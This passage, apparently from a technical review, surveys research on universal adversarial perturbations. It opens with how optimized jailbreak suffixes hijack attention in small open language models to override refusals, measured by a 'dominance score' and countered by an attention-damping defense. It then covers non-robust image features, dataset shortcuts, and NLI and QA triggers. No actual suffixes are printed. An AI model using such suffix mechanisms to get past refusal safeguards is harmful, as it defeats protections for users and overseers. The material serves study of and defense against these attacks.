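In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how suffixes act on these states, mainly in Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They collected 1,200 suffixes, each optimized on a single harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Few are as universal as the image patterns, but the range is wide enough to study what the stronger ones have in common.

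### Blocking and copying the signal

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked one attention route at a time by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer. When they blocked the route from the suffix to the template tokens, nearly all the jailbreaks failed, even though the words of the reply could still draw on the suffix directly. Blocking the other routes, including the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

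The suffix works partly by getting the model to begin with an agreeable word such as "Sure", which leads into the rest of the reply, but the template tokens pass on something more. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the route and forced the reply to start with "Sure" or with meaningless characters, nearly all the jailbreaks still failed. When they supplied a longer agreeable opening, blocking the route still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

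The patching experiment ran in the opposite direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one with a suffix that worked and one with a suffix that failed. They reran each failed prompt, replacing the attention output at the template tokens with that from the successful run. This made most of the failed prompts succeed. Extending the replacement to the first few words of the reply helped a little more.

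The copied output contains everything that attention delivered to the template tokens, from the request as well as the suffix. Patching alone therefore shows where the decision between refusal and compliance takes place, and the blocking experiment links that decision to the suffix. Because both experiments intervene on the model, they are stronger evidence about cause than the comparisons of image logits, which are correlational.

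### The dominance score

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that the output of attention is a sum. Let t be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and let s be the part of that total that comes from the suffix. Both are lists of numbers of the same length. The suffix's dominance score in that layer is

D = (s · t) / (t · t)

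where the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. The score is the share of the total that the suffix supplies, measured along the direction of the total. The scores of all tokens add up to 1.

Suppose the states have only two numbers, and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, −1) and everything else (1, 0), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix's score is (3·4 + 1·0) / 16 = 0.75, the request's is 0 and the remainder's is 0.25. The request scores 0 even though its contribution is not zero, because that contribution is at right angles to the total. If a part of the prompt contributes a vector that points partly against the total, its score is negative, and another part can then score above 1.

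The score differs from the attention weight, because a token with a large weight contributes little if its transformed state is small.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared 100 optimized suffixes with five other kinds of added text on the same 30 harmful requests: random words or characters, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, forceful orders to begin with a harmless phrase, and forceful orders to comply. The dominance of the optimized suffixes, averaged over the upper half of the layers, was more than 1.5 times that of the other additions. The request's score was much lower with the optimized suffixes than with the other additions. In one example, the request's score began to fall after the seventh layer and had almost vanished in the later layers, where the suffix supplied nearly all of the output.

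They then tested whether more universal suffixes are also more dominant. They took 350 suffixes, averaged each one's dominance over a set of requests, and compared this with its success rate across all 741. The rank correlation in layer 20 was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), where 1 would mean that ordering the suffixes by dominance also orders them by success rate. They had used ten requests to find the layers with the strongest relation, and the other twenty gave similar values. Gemma's first and last layers showed no relation. The correlation for 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, was 0.62 in the best layer.

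A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank, leaving much of it to other causes. The interval also somewhat understates the uncertainty, because the 1,200 suffixes came from only 300 searches. Ben-Tov and colleagues kept intermediate versions as well as the final ones, and versions from the same search are likely to resemble each other.

When Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at prompts that the model had refused, suffixes that worked on many other requests still had higher dominance. This is evidence against the idea that high dominance is a result of the jailbreak's success rather than a cause of it.

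### Damping the strongest contributions

If these suffixes work through dominance, weakening it should restore refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues took all the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. The method does not require knowing where the request ends and the suffix begins, so it can run on any prompt, including harmless ones.

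They tested it on 1,500 jailbreak prompts for each of three models. They built each set so that 60% of the prompts initially succeeded, so the starting success rate doesn't measure how vulnerable the models are. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to an older model's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
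|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Most of the jailbreaks stopped working, with little loss of ordinary ability. The effect was smallest on Llama, the largest of the three. These models differ in much more than size, so it is hard to tell whether suffixes rely less on dominance in larger models. Most of the other experiments, including blocking and patching, used only the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and even Llama is far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

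### Where dominance falls short as an explanation

A dominant suffix can still fail, partly because the score measures how much of the attention output comes from the suffix but not what that output does. A large effect on the model's state is not enough unless it is in the right direction. In three of the four models that Ball and colleagues tested, the best predictor of success was the shift away from the state typical of harmful requests, measured along a single internal direction, the refusal direction. The size of the shift in all other directions predicted success less well and inconsistently. When they considered all the factors together, its relation to success was positive in two models and negative in the other two.

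Whether a suffix works also depends on the request. On Vicuna, the best predictor in the same analysis was how strongly the request alone pointed in the refusal direction. Dominance is averaged over requests, so it cannot explain why the same suffix works on one request and fails on another.

A follow-up, *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, February 2026), questions whether the explanation holds for strings in other positions. It tested strings computed for 100 harmful requests on five open models, with each string placed either before or after the request. Neither position worked better on all the models. When the string came after the request, it received much of the reply's attention in the later layers, as the earlier work would suggest. When the string came first, most of the attention in most layers stayed on the request, even though the jailbreak succeeded.

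This weakens the idea that a jailbreak string has to draw attention away from the request, but it may not contradict the dominance result. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention weights rather than dominance scores, and at the words of the reply rather than at the template tokens. The string's position also matters. Information only flows forward, so a suffix cannot change the request's internal states and has to compete with the request at later tokens. A string placed before the request can change those states before the reply is generated, so attention to the request would also carry the string's influence. Consistent with this, the early layers gave more attention to strings placed before the request than the later layers did.

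### Bypassing a rule that still works

When a suffix dominates the input, a model can fail on most inputs without having learned the wrong rule for them. If the suffix supplies almost everything that reaches the last template token, the model may still represent the request as harmful at earlier tokens, but this has little influence on the reply. The damping experiment is the best evidence for this. Reducing 1% of the contributions restored refusal in most cases without retraining, so the ability to refuse those requests must already have been in the weights.

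The case is less clear for images. The networks classify the clean photographs well, so they have some working method for ordinary inputs. But the hybrid images show that this method gives fine detail far more weight than people do. A universal pattern may exploit that method instead of bypassing it.

A shallow rule can also make an added pattern dominate the input. Suppose a network had learned to call any picture with a bright spot in the top right corner a star. Adding such a spot to pictures of moons would make the network call them stars regardless of what else they showed, and the logits would look just like those for the sea lion pattern. The spot would dominate because the network had relied on such spots all along. To distinguish this case from a true bypass, researchers need to find out whether the signal in the pattern also helps the network label ordinary images.

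## Whether universal perturbations carry useful features

One way to find out whether perturbations carry useful features is to train a new network on images whose labels can be predicted only from the perturbation, then test it on ordinary photographs. The network can do well only if the perturbation has something in common with real members of the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues did this with input-specific perturbations in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), and Park and colleagues later repeated it with universal ones. The new networks learned far less from the universal perturbations, though part of the difference may come from how networks learn rather than from what the perturbations contain.

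### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Then

usefulness of f = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness of f = average of the lowest value of y · f(x + r), over all changes r no larger than ε

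A feature is useful if the first number is positive. A useful feature is robust if the second number is also positive, and non-robust if the second number is negative, which means a small change to the input can reverse the feature's relation to the label.

The simplest case is a feature that measures how strongly one fixed pattern is present in an image. If that strength varies between photographs with a standard deviation of σ, scaling the variance to 1 means dividing by σ. A change of length ε along the pattern then moves the feature by ε/σ, so

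robust usefulness = usefulness − ε/σ

Suppose ε = 0.5 and two features each have a usefulness of 0.8. One is a broad contrast between light and dark areas, with σ = 5, and its robust usefulness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The other is a faint texture with σ = 0.1, and its robust usefulness is 0.8 − 5 = −4.2. The two features predict the label equally well on ordinary photographs, so ordinary training does not discourage a model from using the texture.

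Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that this definition also covers features whose fragile part does not help predict the label. The sum of a robust feature and a fragile quantity unrelated to the label still predicts the label because of the first part, but a small change to the input can reverse that prediction through the second. The sum therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept the point but reply that their experiment excludes such cases, since a network could not learn the classes from the fragile part alone.

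### Training on images with the wrong labels

The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a subset of ImageNet. It had five steps:

1. Train a network on the original images with their correct labels.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Add a small input-specific perturbation that makes the network assign the image to the target class, and change the image's label to match. The result might look like a horse and have the label "cat".
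4. Train a new network from scratch on these images only.
5. Test the new network on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the new label is unrelated to the visible object. With fixed targets, each class is assigned the label of one particular other class, so all horses might be labeled as ships. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images.

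| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The test images contain no computed perturbations. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned to detect those quirks and would score no better than chance (10% on CIFAR-10). To recognize an ordinary cat, it must have learned something that occurs both in the perturbations aimed at "cat" and in real pictures of cats.

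Fixed targets are a harder test because a network could fit those labels perfectly by learning what horses look like and calling them ships. Such a network would get every test image wrong. The new network got 43.7% of them right, so it had learned a good deal from the perturbations even though that easily visible rule was available.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network architectures on the images with fixed targets. The architectures that learned most from the perturbations were also the ones that, given ordinary training instead, the same kind of perturbation fooled most often. This supports their explanation of why perturbations transfer between networks: separately trained networks come to use the same non-robust features.

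### Leaked features and plain bugs

Two replies from 2019 narrowed the conclusion, and the first concerns the random targets. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is at first unrelated to the label. Perturbing each image toward its new label then raises the average score of images labeled "cat" by 0.1 and lowers that of images labeled "dog" by 0.1. A new network could learn from this small difference in an ordinary, robust feature. With fixed targets it could not, because a dog labeled "cat" would still score −0.9.

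Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this leakage matters by training a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images when trained with random targets, but only 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained with fixed targets. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but 88% is the accuracy for the ImageNet subset. Goh used CIFAR-10, for which the corresponding accuracy is 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share of the accuracy than the comparison suggests. This correction doesn't affect the results with fixed targets.

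The second reply showed that some adversarial perturbations carry no useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made perturbations that fooled one network about 99% of the time but fooled a newly trained network of the same design less than 2% of the time. In the retraining experiment with fixed targets, a new network trained with these perturbations classified less than 3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 24% to 33% for standard perturbations. It had learned to predict the shifted label from the visible content of the image, and gave most test images that label.

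Nakkiran also built a task in which no fragile pattern predicts the label. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple rule would withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network trained until it memorized the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training early produced a robust network, so in this case the weakness came from overfitting.

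Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transferred to other networks nor helped a new network learn, which fits their view that these two properties occur together.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) confirmed both results in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They repeated the original experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. With perturbations made not to transfer, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, respectively.

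They also estimated how common such bugs are among standard perturbations. For each successful perturbation, they measured how much it changed the combined output of four other networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting point. They compared this change with the difference in output between real images of the two classes. When each pixel value could change by at most 3 out of 255, 39.6% of the perturbations produced less than a tenth of that difference. The share fell to 14.5% at a limit of 5 and 0.2% at a limit of 8. This suggests that very small perturbations often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly use features that similar networks share.

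### The same experiment with universal perturbations

Park and colleagues tested whether a pattern that works on thousands of images is more likely to contain a real feature of the target class than one computed for a single image. They used ImageNet-M10, which has ten broad classes, such as birds and trucks, each combining six of ImageNet's narrower ones. They chose target classes at random and added universal perturbations instead of input-specific ones. Universal perturbations fail on some images, so the researchers kept only the images on which the pattern worked and made the input-specific training set smaller to match.

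The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. Guessing would give 10% in every row.

| Images and type of size limit | Input-specific | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, total length | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, each pixel | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total length | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Universal perturbations carry some useful signal, but a new network learns much less from them. Each pixel could change by at most 8 out of 255. At that limit, Crawford and colleagues found almost no bugs among input-specific perturbations, though they used different images.

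Park and colleagues then varied the size of the base set, K, using the limit on total length:

| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy is lower even when a perturbation has to work on only two images. The size of that first drop is uncertain, because the 74.5% is the best result from a search over training settings, while the figures for larger K come from one fixed setting. This also explains why the figure for K = 256 is lower than the 23.2% in the main comparison. The rise from K = 2 to K = 4 suggests that differences of a few points mean little, but the fall from 57.4% to 34.3% is too large to dismiss this way.

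Lack of strength doesn't explain the drop. If a common perturbation were less informative because it has to divide its strength among the images, a perturbation for two images should be about as informative as an input-specific one of half the length. But Park and colleagues got 76.6% with half-length input-specific perturbations, slightly more than with full-length ones. The kind of perturbation that works on two images at once seems to be different from the kind that works best on each.

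Differences between the base images do not explain much either. When Park and colleagues computed each perturbation from images of a single broad class, such as dogs, accuracy was 23.9%, and with a single narrow class, such as one breed of terrier, it was 27.1%. So a perturbation that only has to work on similar-looking dogs is almost as uninformative as one that works on all kinds of images.

Universal perturbations also transferred less well than input-specific ones. Park and colleagues took perturbed images that fooled the original network and tested them on a second network of the same design and a third of a different design. For all ten target classes, the input-specific perturbations produced the target label more often on both of the new networks. This agrees with the retraining result, since a feature that many networks learn should help a perturbation transfer.

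### Patterns that look more like their targets

The universal perturbations nevertheless looked more meaningful to people. With the contrast increased, they contained shapes such as birds' heads and the outlines of cars, whereas the input-specific perturbations looked like noise.

To check that the networks responded to these shapes, Park and colleagues cut 64 random square patches from each pattern and measured each patch's success rate. The most effective patches were those in which a person could best recognize the target class. This held after they scaled the patches to equal strength, so the recognizable patches weren't more effective only because they were stronger.

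They also shifted the perturbations horizontally and vertically before adding them to the images. The effect of input-specific perturbations fell to chance when they were shifted by more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept some of their effect. This is expected because a universal pattern works on both a photograph and a shifted copy of it. If the network largely ignores shifts, moving the photograph one way is equivalent to moving the pattern the other way, so the shifted pattern should work too.

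An input-specific perturbation therefore depends on its position relative to the picture, but it usually survives changes made to both together. When Crawford and colleagues moved, flipped and recolored whole perturbed images, 95.1% kept the target label.

The bird's head is not good evidence that universal perturbations use the robust features people rely on. Park and colleagues tested stronger versions of the patterns on an adversarially trained network. It did not respond to them at any strength they tried, although it did respond to patterns computed for that network. A network can apparently be sensitive to a bird's head far too faint for people to notice. This is consistent with *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that accompany meaningful ones. How meaningful the patterns looked and how informative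 they were also changed at different rates as the base set grew. Recognizable shapes became clear only at about K = 64, after most of the accuracy had been lost.

### What the low accuracy measures

The retraining experiment might underestimate the useful features that universal perturbations carry. If every image labeled "bird" contained the same pattern, a new network could fit the labels by detecting any small part of that pattern, without learning anything else about birds.

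Park and colleagues computed a new universal perturbation for each batch of images, and report that using more distinct ones improved accuracy only marginally. But different perturbations for the same target looked much alike, even with an added penalty meant to make them differ. Targeting narrower classes, such as particular kinds of bird, produced clearly different patterns. They say that increasing the visual variety had limited effect on accuracy, but give no figures.

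The results for small base sets are stronger evidence against the objection. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per narrow class, so ImageNet-M10 has about 78,000. If each pattern was used only for the 16 images in its base set, there were still several thousand patterns at K = 16, yet accuracy was less than half of what it was at K = 1. A shortage of patterns therefore can't fully explain the lower accuracy, although the patterns may still have been too similar.

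A more basic reason not to treat 23.2% as the amount of useful information in the patterns is that the training set is compatible with an excellent classifier and also with many poor ones. Park and colleagues kept only the images that a trained network assigned to the target class, so that network fits all the new labels, and an ordinary network of this kind labels 95.7% of the test images correctly. The new network ended up as one of the poor classifiers. The input-specific training set is also compatible with both kinds, yet it led to a much better classifier. The comparison shows which perturbations lead a new network toward features of real photographs, and this depends on the training method as well as on the patterns.

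Another of their tests supports this reading. They froze the internal features of normally trained networks and trained only a final linear layer on the images with universal perturbations, using the per-pixel limit. Accuracy was 36.9% with features from the network used to generate the perturbations and 35.0% with features from a network with a different initialization, compared with 26.5% for a network trained from scratch. The perturbations therefore contain more usable signal than a network learns from them when trained from scratch.

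Leakage could have the opposite effect and make the patterns seem more useful than they are. A linear layer on the features of an adversarially trained network reached 22.3%, not far below 26.5%, so robust features could account for much of the result. But when Park and colleagues switched to fixed targets, for which robust features are misleading, a new network still reached up to 19.1%, clearly above chance, so universal perturbations do carry a weak non-robust signal.

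Crawford and colleagues did not include universal perturbations in their replication, so the evidence for the size of the gap still comes from Park and colleagues' own experiments, which all used networks of modest size and ten classes.

### A case in which one pattern is enough

Universality doesn't by itself make a perturbation uninformative. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analyzed a network with one hidden layer, two classes, and training images nearly at right angles to one another. Such a network ends up with a straight decision boundary. The most effective perturbation for any image, given a target t of +1 or −1, is

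r = ε · t · s / |s|, where s = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λₙyₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training images, y₁ to yₙ are their labels, λ₁ to λₙ are positive weights, and |s| is the length of s. The perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. It depends on the image being perturbed only through the target, so every image receives either one pattern or its negative.

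A new network trained on the perturbed images has a boundary with two parts. One comes from the visible, wrongly labeled images, and the other is a multiple of the original network's boundary. When the targets are random and there are many images, the first part mostly cancels out, and the new network agrees with the original on most inputs. Because the boundary in this setting is straight, there is only one direction to learn, and universal perturbations are as informative as possible.

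In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), the same three researchers dropped the assumption about right angles but required a very wide network. Each perturbation is still approximately a weighted sum of all the training images, but the weights now also depend on the image being perturbed, so perturbations for different images combine the training data differently. This may be why a new network learns more from thousands of input-specific perturbations than from one common pattern, though the theory covers only two classes and does not predict Park and colleagues' figures.

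### Directions that the classifier relies on

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that classifiers need what universal perturbations exploit, even if the perturbations themselves carry little useful signal. For each class, they looked for the directions in which the decision boundary curves most. Moving an image along one of these directions changed the score for that class in much the same way whatever the image showed. Adding faint diamond-shaped striping made one network classify pictures of deer and other things as frogs.

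Write a for the strength of such a pattern in an image and b for everything else in the image. Jetley and colleagues found that the class score is approximately a sum:

score(a, b) ≈ G(a) + H(b)

If that holds, changing *a* adds the same amount to the score for every *b*, which is why one pattern can work on many images. It also explains why universal perturbations tend to move images into a few classes, since each direction belongs to a particular class.

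They then tested whether the network depends on these directions to classify ordinary images. They kept only the part of each image that lay in a chosen set of directions and gave the result to the unchanged network. A fairly small number of strongly curved directions was often enough to preserve most of its accuracy, while the same number of flat directions was of little use. Both universal and input-specific perturbations lay mostly in the directions most useful for classification.

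Removing such directions as a defense also lowers accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels across and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. The accuracy of AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Input-specific perturbations computed beforehand changed only 41.65% of its labels, down from 100%. When made ten times stronger, the same perturbations changed 88.30% and were still small compared with the photographs.

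These results are compatible with those of Park and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Jetley and colleagues measured what a trained network uses to classify ordinary images, and their accuracy figures are for many directions combined. Park and colleagues measured what a new network learns when universal patterns are its only clue to the labels.

An invented example shows how a perturbation can dominate a network's output even though the feature it carries is only slightly useful. Suppose a network adds up 25 independent clues, each worth +1 or −1, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. If each clue is right 60% of the time, the network is right 84.6% of the time. Suppose also that one clue is a texture so faint that it stays almost invisible when made 26 times stronger. Setting that clue to +26 makes the total positive for every input, since the other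 24 can subtract at most 24, so its dominance is complete. A network that learned only this clue would be right 60% of the time, and the original network would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy without it.

In this example, the universal perturbation exploits a real feature that the network uses. The feature is weak, but the network wrongly puts no limit on how much it can affect the output. This explanation would fit both studies, but neither tested it directly, since Jetley and colleagues removed whole sets of directions rather than the direction of a single universal perturbation.

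Jetley and colleagues also caution against calling this kind of vulnerability overfitting. The most vulnerable directions gave nearly the same accuracy on training and test images, and the two accuracies diverged only in less vulnerable directions. Nakkiran's black and white images show that overfitting can cause adversarial failures, but it does not seem to be the main cause in the networks they studied.

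### Useful for which task

In all these experiments, "useful" means helpful for predicting the labels of one dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful in a broader sense in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They made versions of CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then trained networks on these versions using ordinary training with labels and three methods without labels, including filling in hidden parts of an image and removing noise from it. They measured how accurately a linear classifier could name the class from what each network had learned, as a share of the accuracy that the same method reached on the original images.

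On the small version of ImageNet, non-robust features gave 65% of the original accuracy when the network learned from labels, but only 14% when it learned by removing noise. Robust features gave 88% and 86%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four methods was 79% for robust features and 31% for non-robust ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that work for one way of learning. Their comparison may favor learning with labels, because they extracted the features from networks trained that way. They also did not test universal perturbations separately. But their results show that a feature can predict the labels of new test images and still carry little other information about what the images contain.

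## Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but is not the rule the designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish it from an overfitted rule because it fails only when the kind of data changes, while an overfitted rule fails even on new data of the same kind. One of their examples is a classifier that recognizes cows on grass but not on a beach. Another is a system that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by identifying the hospital that took the scan, for instance from a metal token in the image, and relying on how common pneumonia was there.

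A shortcut like this should make a universal perturbation easy to find. Pasting the metal token into any scan should push the diagnosis the same way, like the bright spot in the example of the stars and moons. The reverse inference is weaker. Geirhos and colleagues write only that a successful adversarial attack indicates that "something akin to shortcut learning may be occurring". A trigger can also work for reasons unrelated to any regularity in the data, so calling it a shortcut requires more than a high success rate. Three tests help:

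1. Correlation: in the training data, the trigger's words or pattern occur unusually often with the label that the trigger produces.
2. Use: the trigger works because of this correlation. Other additions with the same correlation should then work too.
3. Repair: training on data without the correlation removes the effect, even for triggers that played no part in changing the data.

Passing only one test is weak evidence of a shortcut. Large datasets contain many correlations, and a model doesn't use all of them, so finding one in the data doesn't show that the model relies on it. Developers can also train a model to ignore a particular string regardless of why it worked, so a repair is evidence of a shortcut only if it extends to other strings.

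### One word that changes the label

The clearest case comes from models that judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The model chooses among three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "neutral" if it might be true, and "contradiction" if it cannot be true. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the label for "There are animals outdoors" is entailment, and the label for "The dogs are chasing a stick" is neutral.

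In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) put one word before every hypothesis in SNLI, a large collection of such pairs. They used two models to compute the words, then tested them on those two and a third. The table averages their results over the three models and, in the last column, also over the five words they list for each label.

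| Correct label | Accuracy without an added word | Accuracy with one added word |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.9% | 0.6% |
| Neutral | 82.5% | 12.9% |
| Contradiction | 85.4% | 70.2% |

The paper's best-known figure, a fall in accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on entailment pairs, matches the average for the word "championship". The word "nobody" lowered accuracy further, to 0.23%, and made one model label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The third model, which was not used in the search, did as badly on these pairs as the other two.

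### How the words got their power

Paid workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses by reading a premise and writing one sentence for each of the three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found signs that many workers saved effort in the same ways. For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a detail, and for a contradiction, they often used a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping. These regularities are called annotation artifacts. The instructions may have encouraged some of them, since the sample entailment was about animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailed sentences.

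A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs, although the label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34.3%. Poliak and colleagues found that models without access to the premise did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten natural language inference datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019).

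To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Suppose a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label. "Nobody" occurs in 30 of them, and 27 of those are contradictions. Then

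PMI(nobody, contradiction) = log [ (27/3000) / ((30/3000) · (1000/3000)) ] = log 2.7 ≈ 0.99

A word that occurs equally often with all three labels has a PMI of log 1 = 0. The maximum here is log 3 ≈ 1.10, for a word that occurs only in contradictions. A word that occurs just once, in a contradiction, would also reach this maximum, so Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to every count before computing PMI. That word's counts become 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to about 0.01.

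Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses this way and checked where their triggers fell. "Nobody" ranks first for contradiction. All ten triggers they list for pushing answers toward contradiction are in the top 3%, and eight of the ten for neutral are in the top 2%. The trigger words therefore pass the correlation test.

To test whether models use these shortcuts, they took high-ranking words straight from the data, without any search on the model. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to entailed hypotheses reduced one model's accuracy from 89.46% to between 1.45% and 3.77%. The most informative of these words is "tv", because it lowered accuracy the most and putting it in front of a true statement doesn't make the statement false. Some of the other words arguably change the right answer, since "nobody" and "no" are negations, and a sentence about sad animals doesn't follow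 from a premise that only mentions animals.

"Nobody" occurs in only about 0.1% of the contradictions in SNLI. A model could ignore the word and lose almost no test accuracy, yet adding it to an input determines the model's answer nearly every time. A trigger's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model's ordinary accuracy depends on the same cue.

### Failures without a trigger

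Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set to see whether models trained on SNLI also fail on ordinary pairs whose artifacts point to the wrong label. They called a pair easy if the classifier given only the hypothesis had labeled it correctly, and hard if it had not. They tested three model designs, two of which Wallace and colleagues later attacked. Those two labeled 92.4% and 92.6% of the easy pairs correctly, but only 69.4% and 71.3% of the hard ones.

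The models rely partly on the artifacts. A model that used only the simple classifier's cues would get every hard pair wrong, and guessing would get about 33% right. Some hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons. Adding a word can push accuracy close to zero even in a model that has learned much of the task.

Adding words was much less effective on contradictions. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models recognize entailment partly by how many words the two sentences share. Workers often wrote an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise. As a result, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. One fixed word cannot raise the overlap for every pair, which would explain why the triggers meant to produce "entailment" mostly failed, and why only half of them have a high PMI. A model can therefore rely on a shortcut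 that no universal trigger can exploit, so the absence of triggers is not evidence that it has no shortcuts.

### Changing the data

The evidence for SNLI is weakest on the repair test, partly because artifacts are difficult to remove. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, creating a new artifact. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

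Using expert writers can reduce these shortcuts. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three most predictive words in sentences by lay writers were all negations, compared with one of the three in sentences by experts. But the models were trained only on the lay writers' sentences, so the expert sentences may contain other artifacts that the models could not have learned.

Another approach keeps the data and changes the weight of each example. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to pairs that a model can already label from the hypothesis alone. This raised accuracy on SNLI by 0.20 percentage points. Since SNLI's test set contains the same artifacts as its training set, such a small change is weak evidence about whether "nobody" would still fool the model.

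The most direct attempt at a repair was on a different task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) added triggers to the training data and retrained the classifier. Accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, compared with about 90% without a trigger. This partial success is hard to interpret because their triggers are phrases of strong praise or abuse, which might also change how a person judges a review that begins with one. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words with an obvious sentiment, and a meaningless three-word string still reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

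### Triggers that word counts explain less well

Wallace and colleagues also tested models that answer a question by copying a phrase from a paragraph. They started each paragraph with a string containing an answer they had chosen in advance, such as "new york" for every question beginning with "where". They counted a success only when the model returned exactly that answer.

To test whether word statistics explained the triggers, they compared the triggers with two simpler additions: the chosen answer alone, and the answer surrounded by words with a high PMI for that type of question. For the second, they made 20 random strings and reported the best. The table gives the success rates on the model used to compute the triggers.

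| Question word | Trigger | Chosen answer alone | Answer with high-PMI words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Who | 48.3% | 13.8% | 25.5% |
| When | 44.0% | 28.6% | 29.1% |
| Where | 46.7% | 16.9% | 19.9% |

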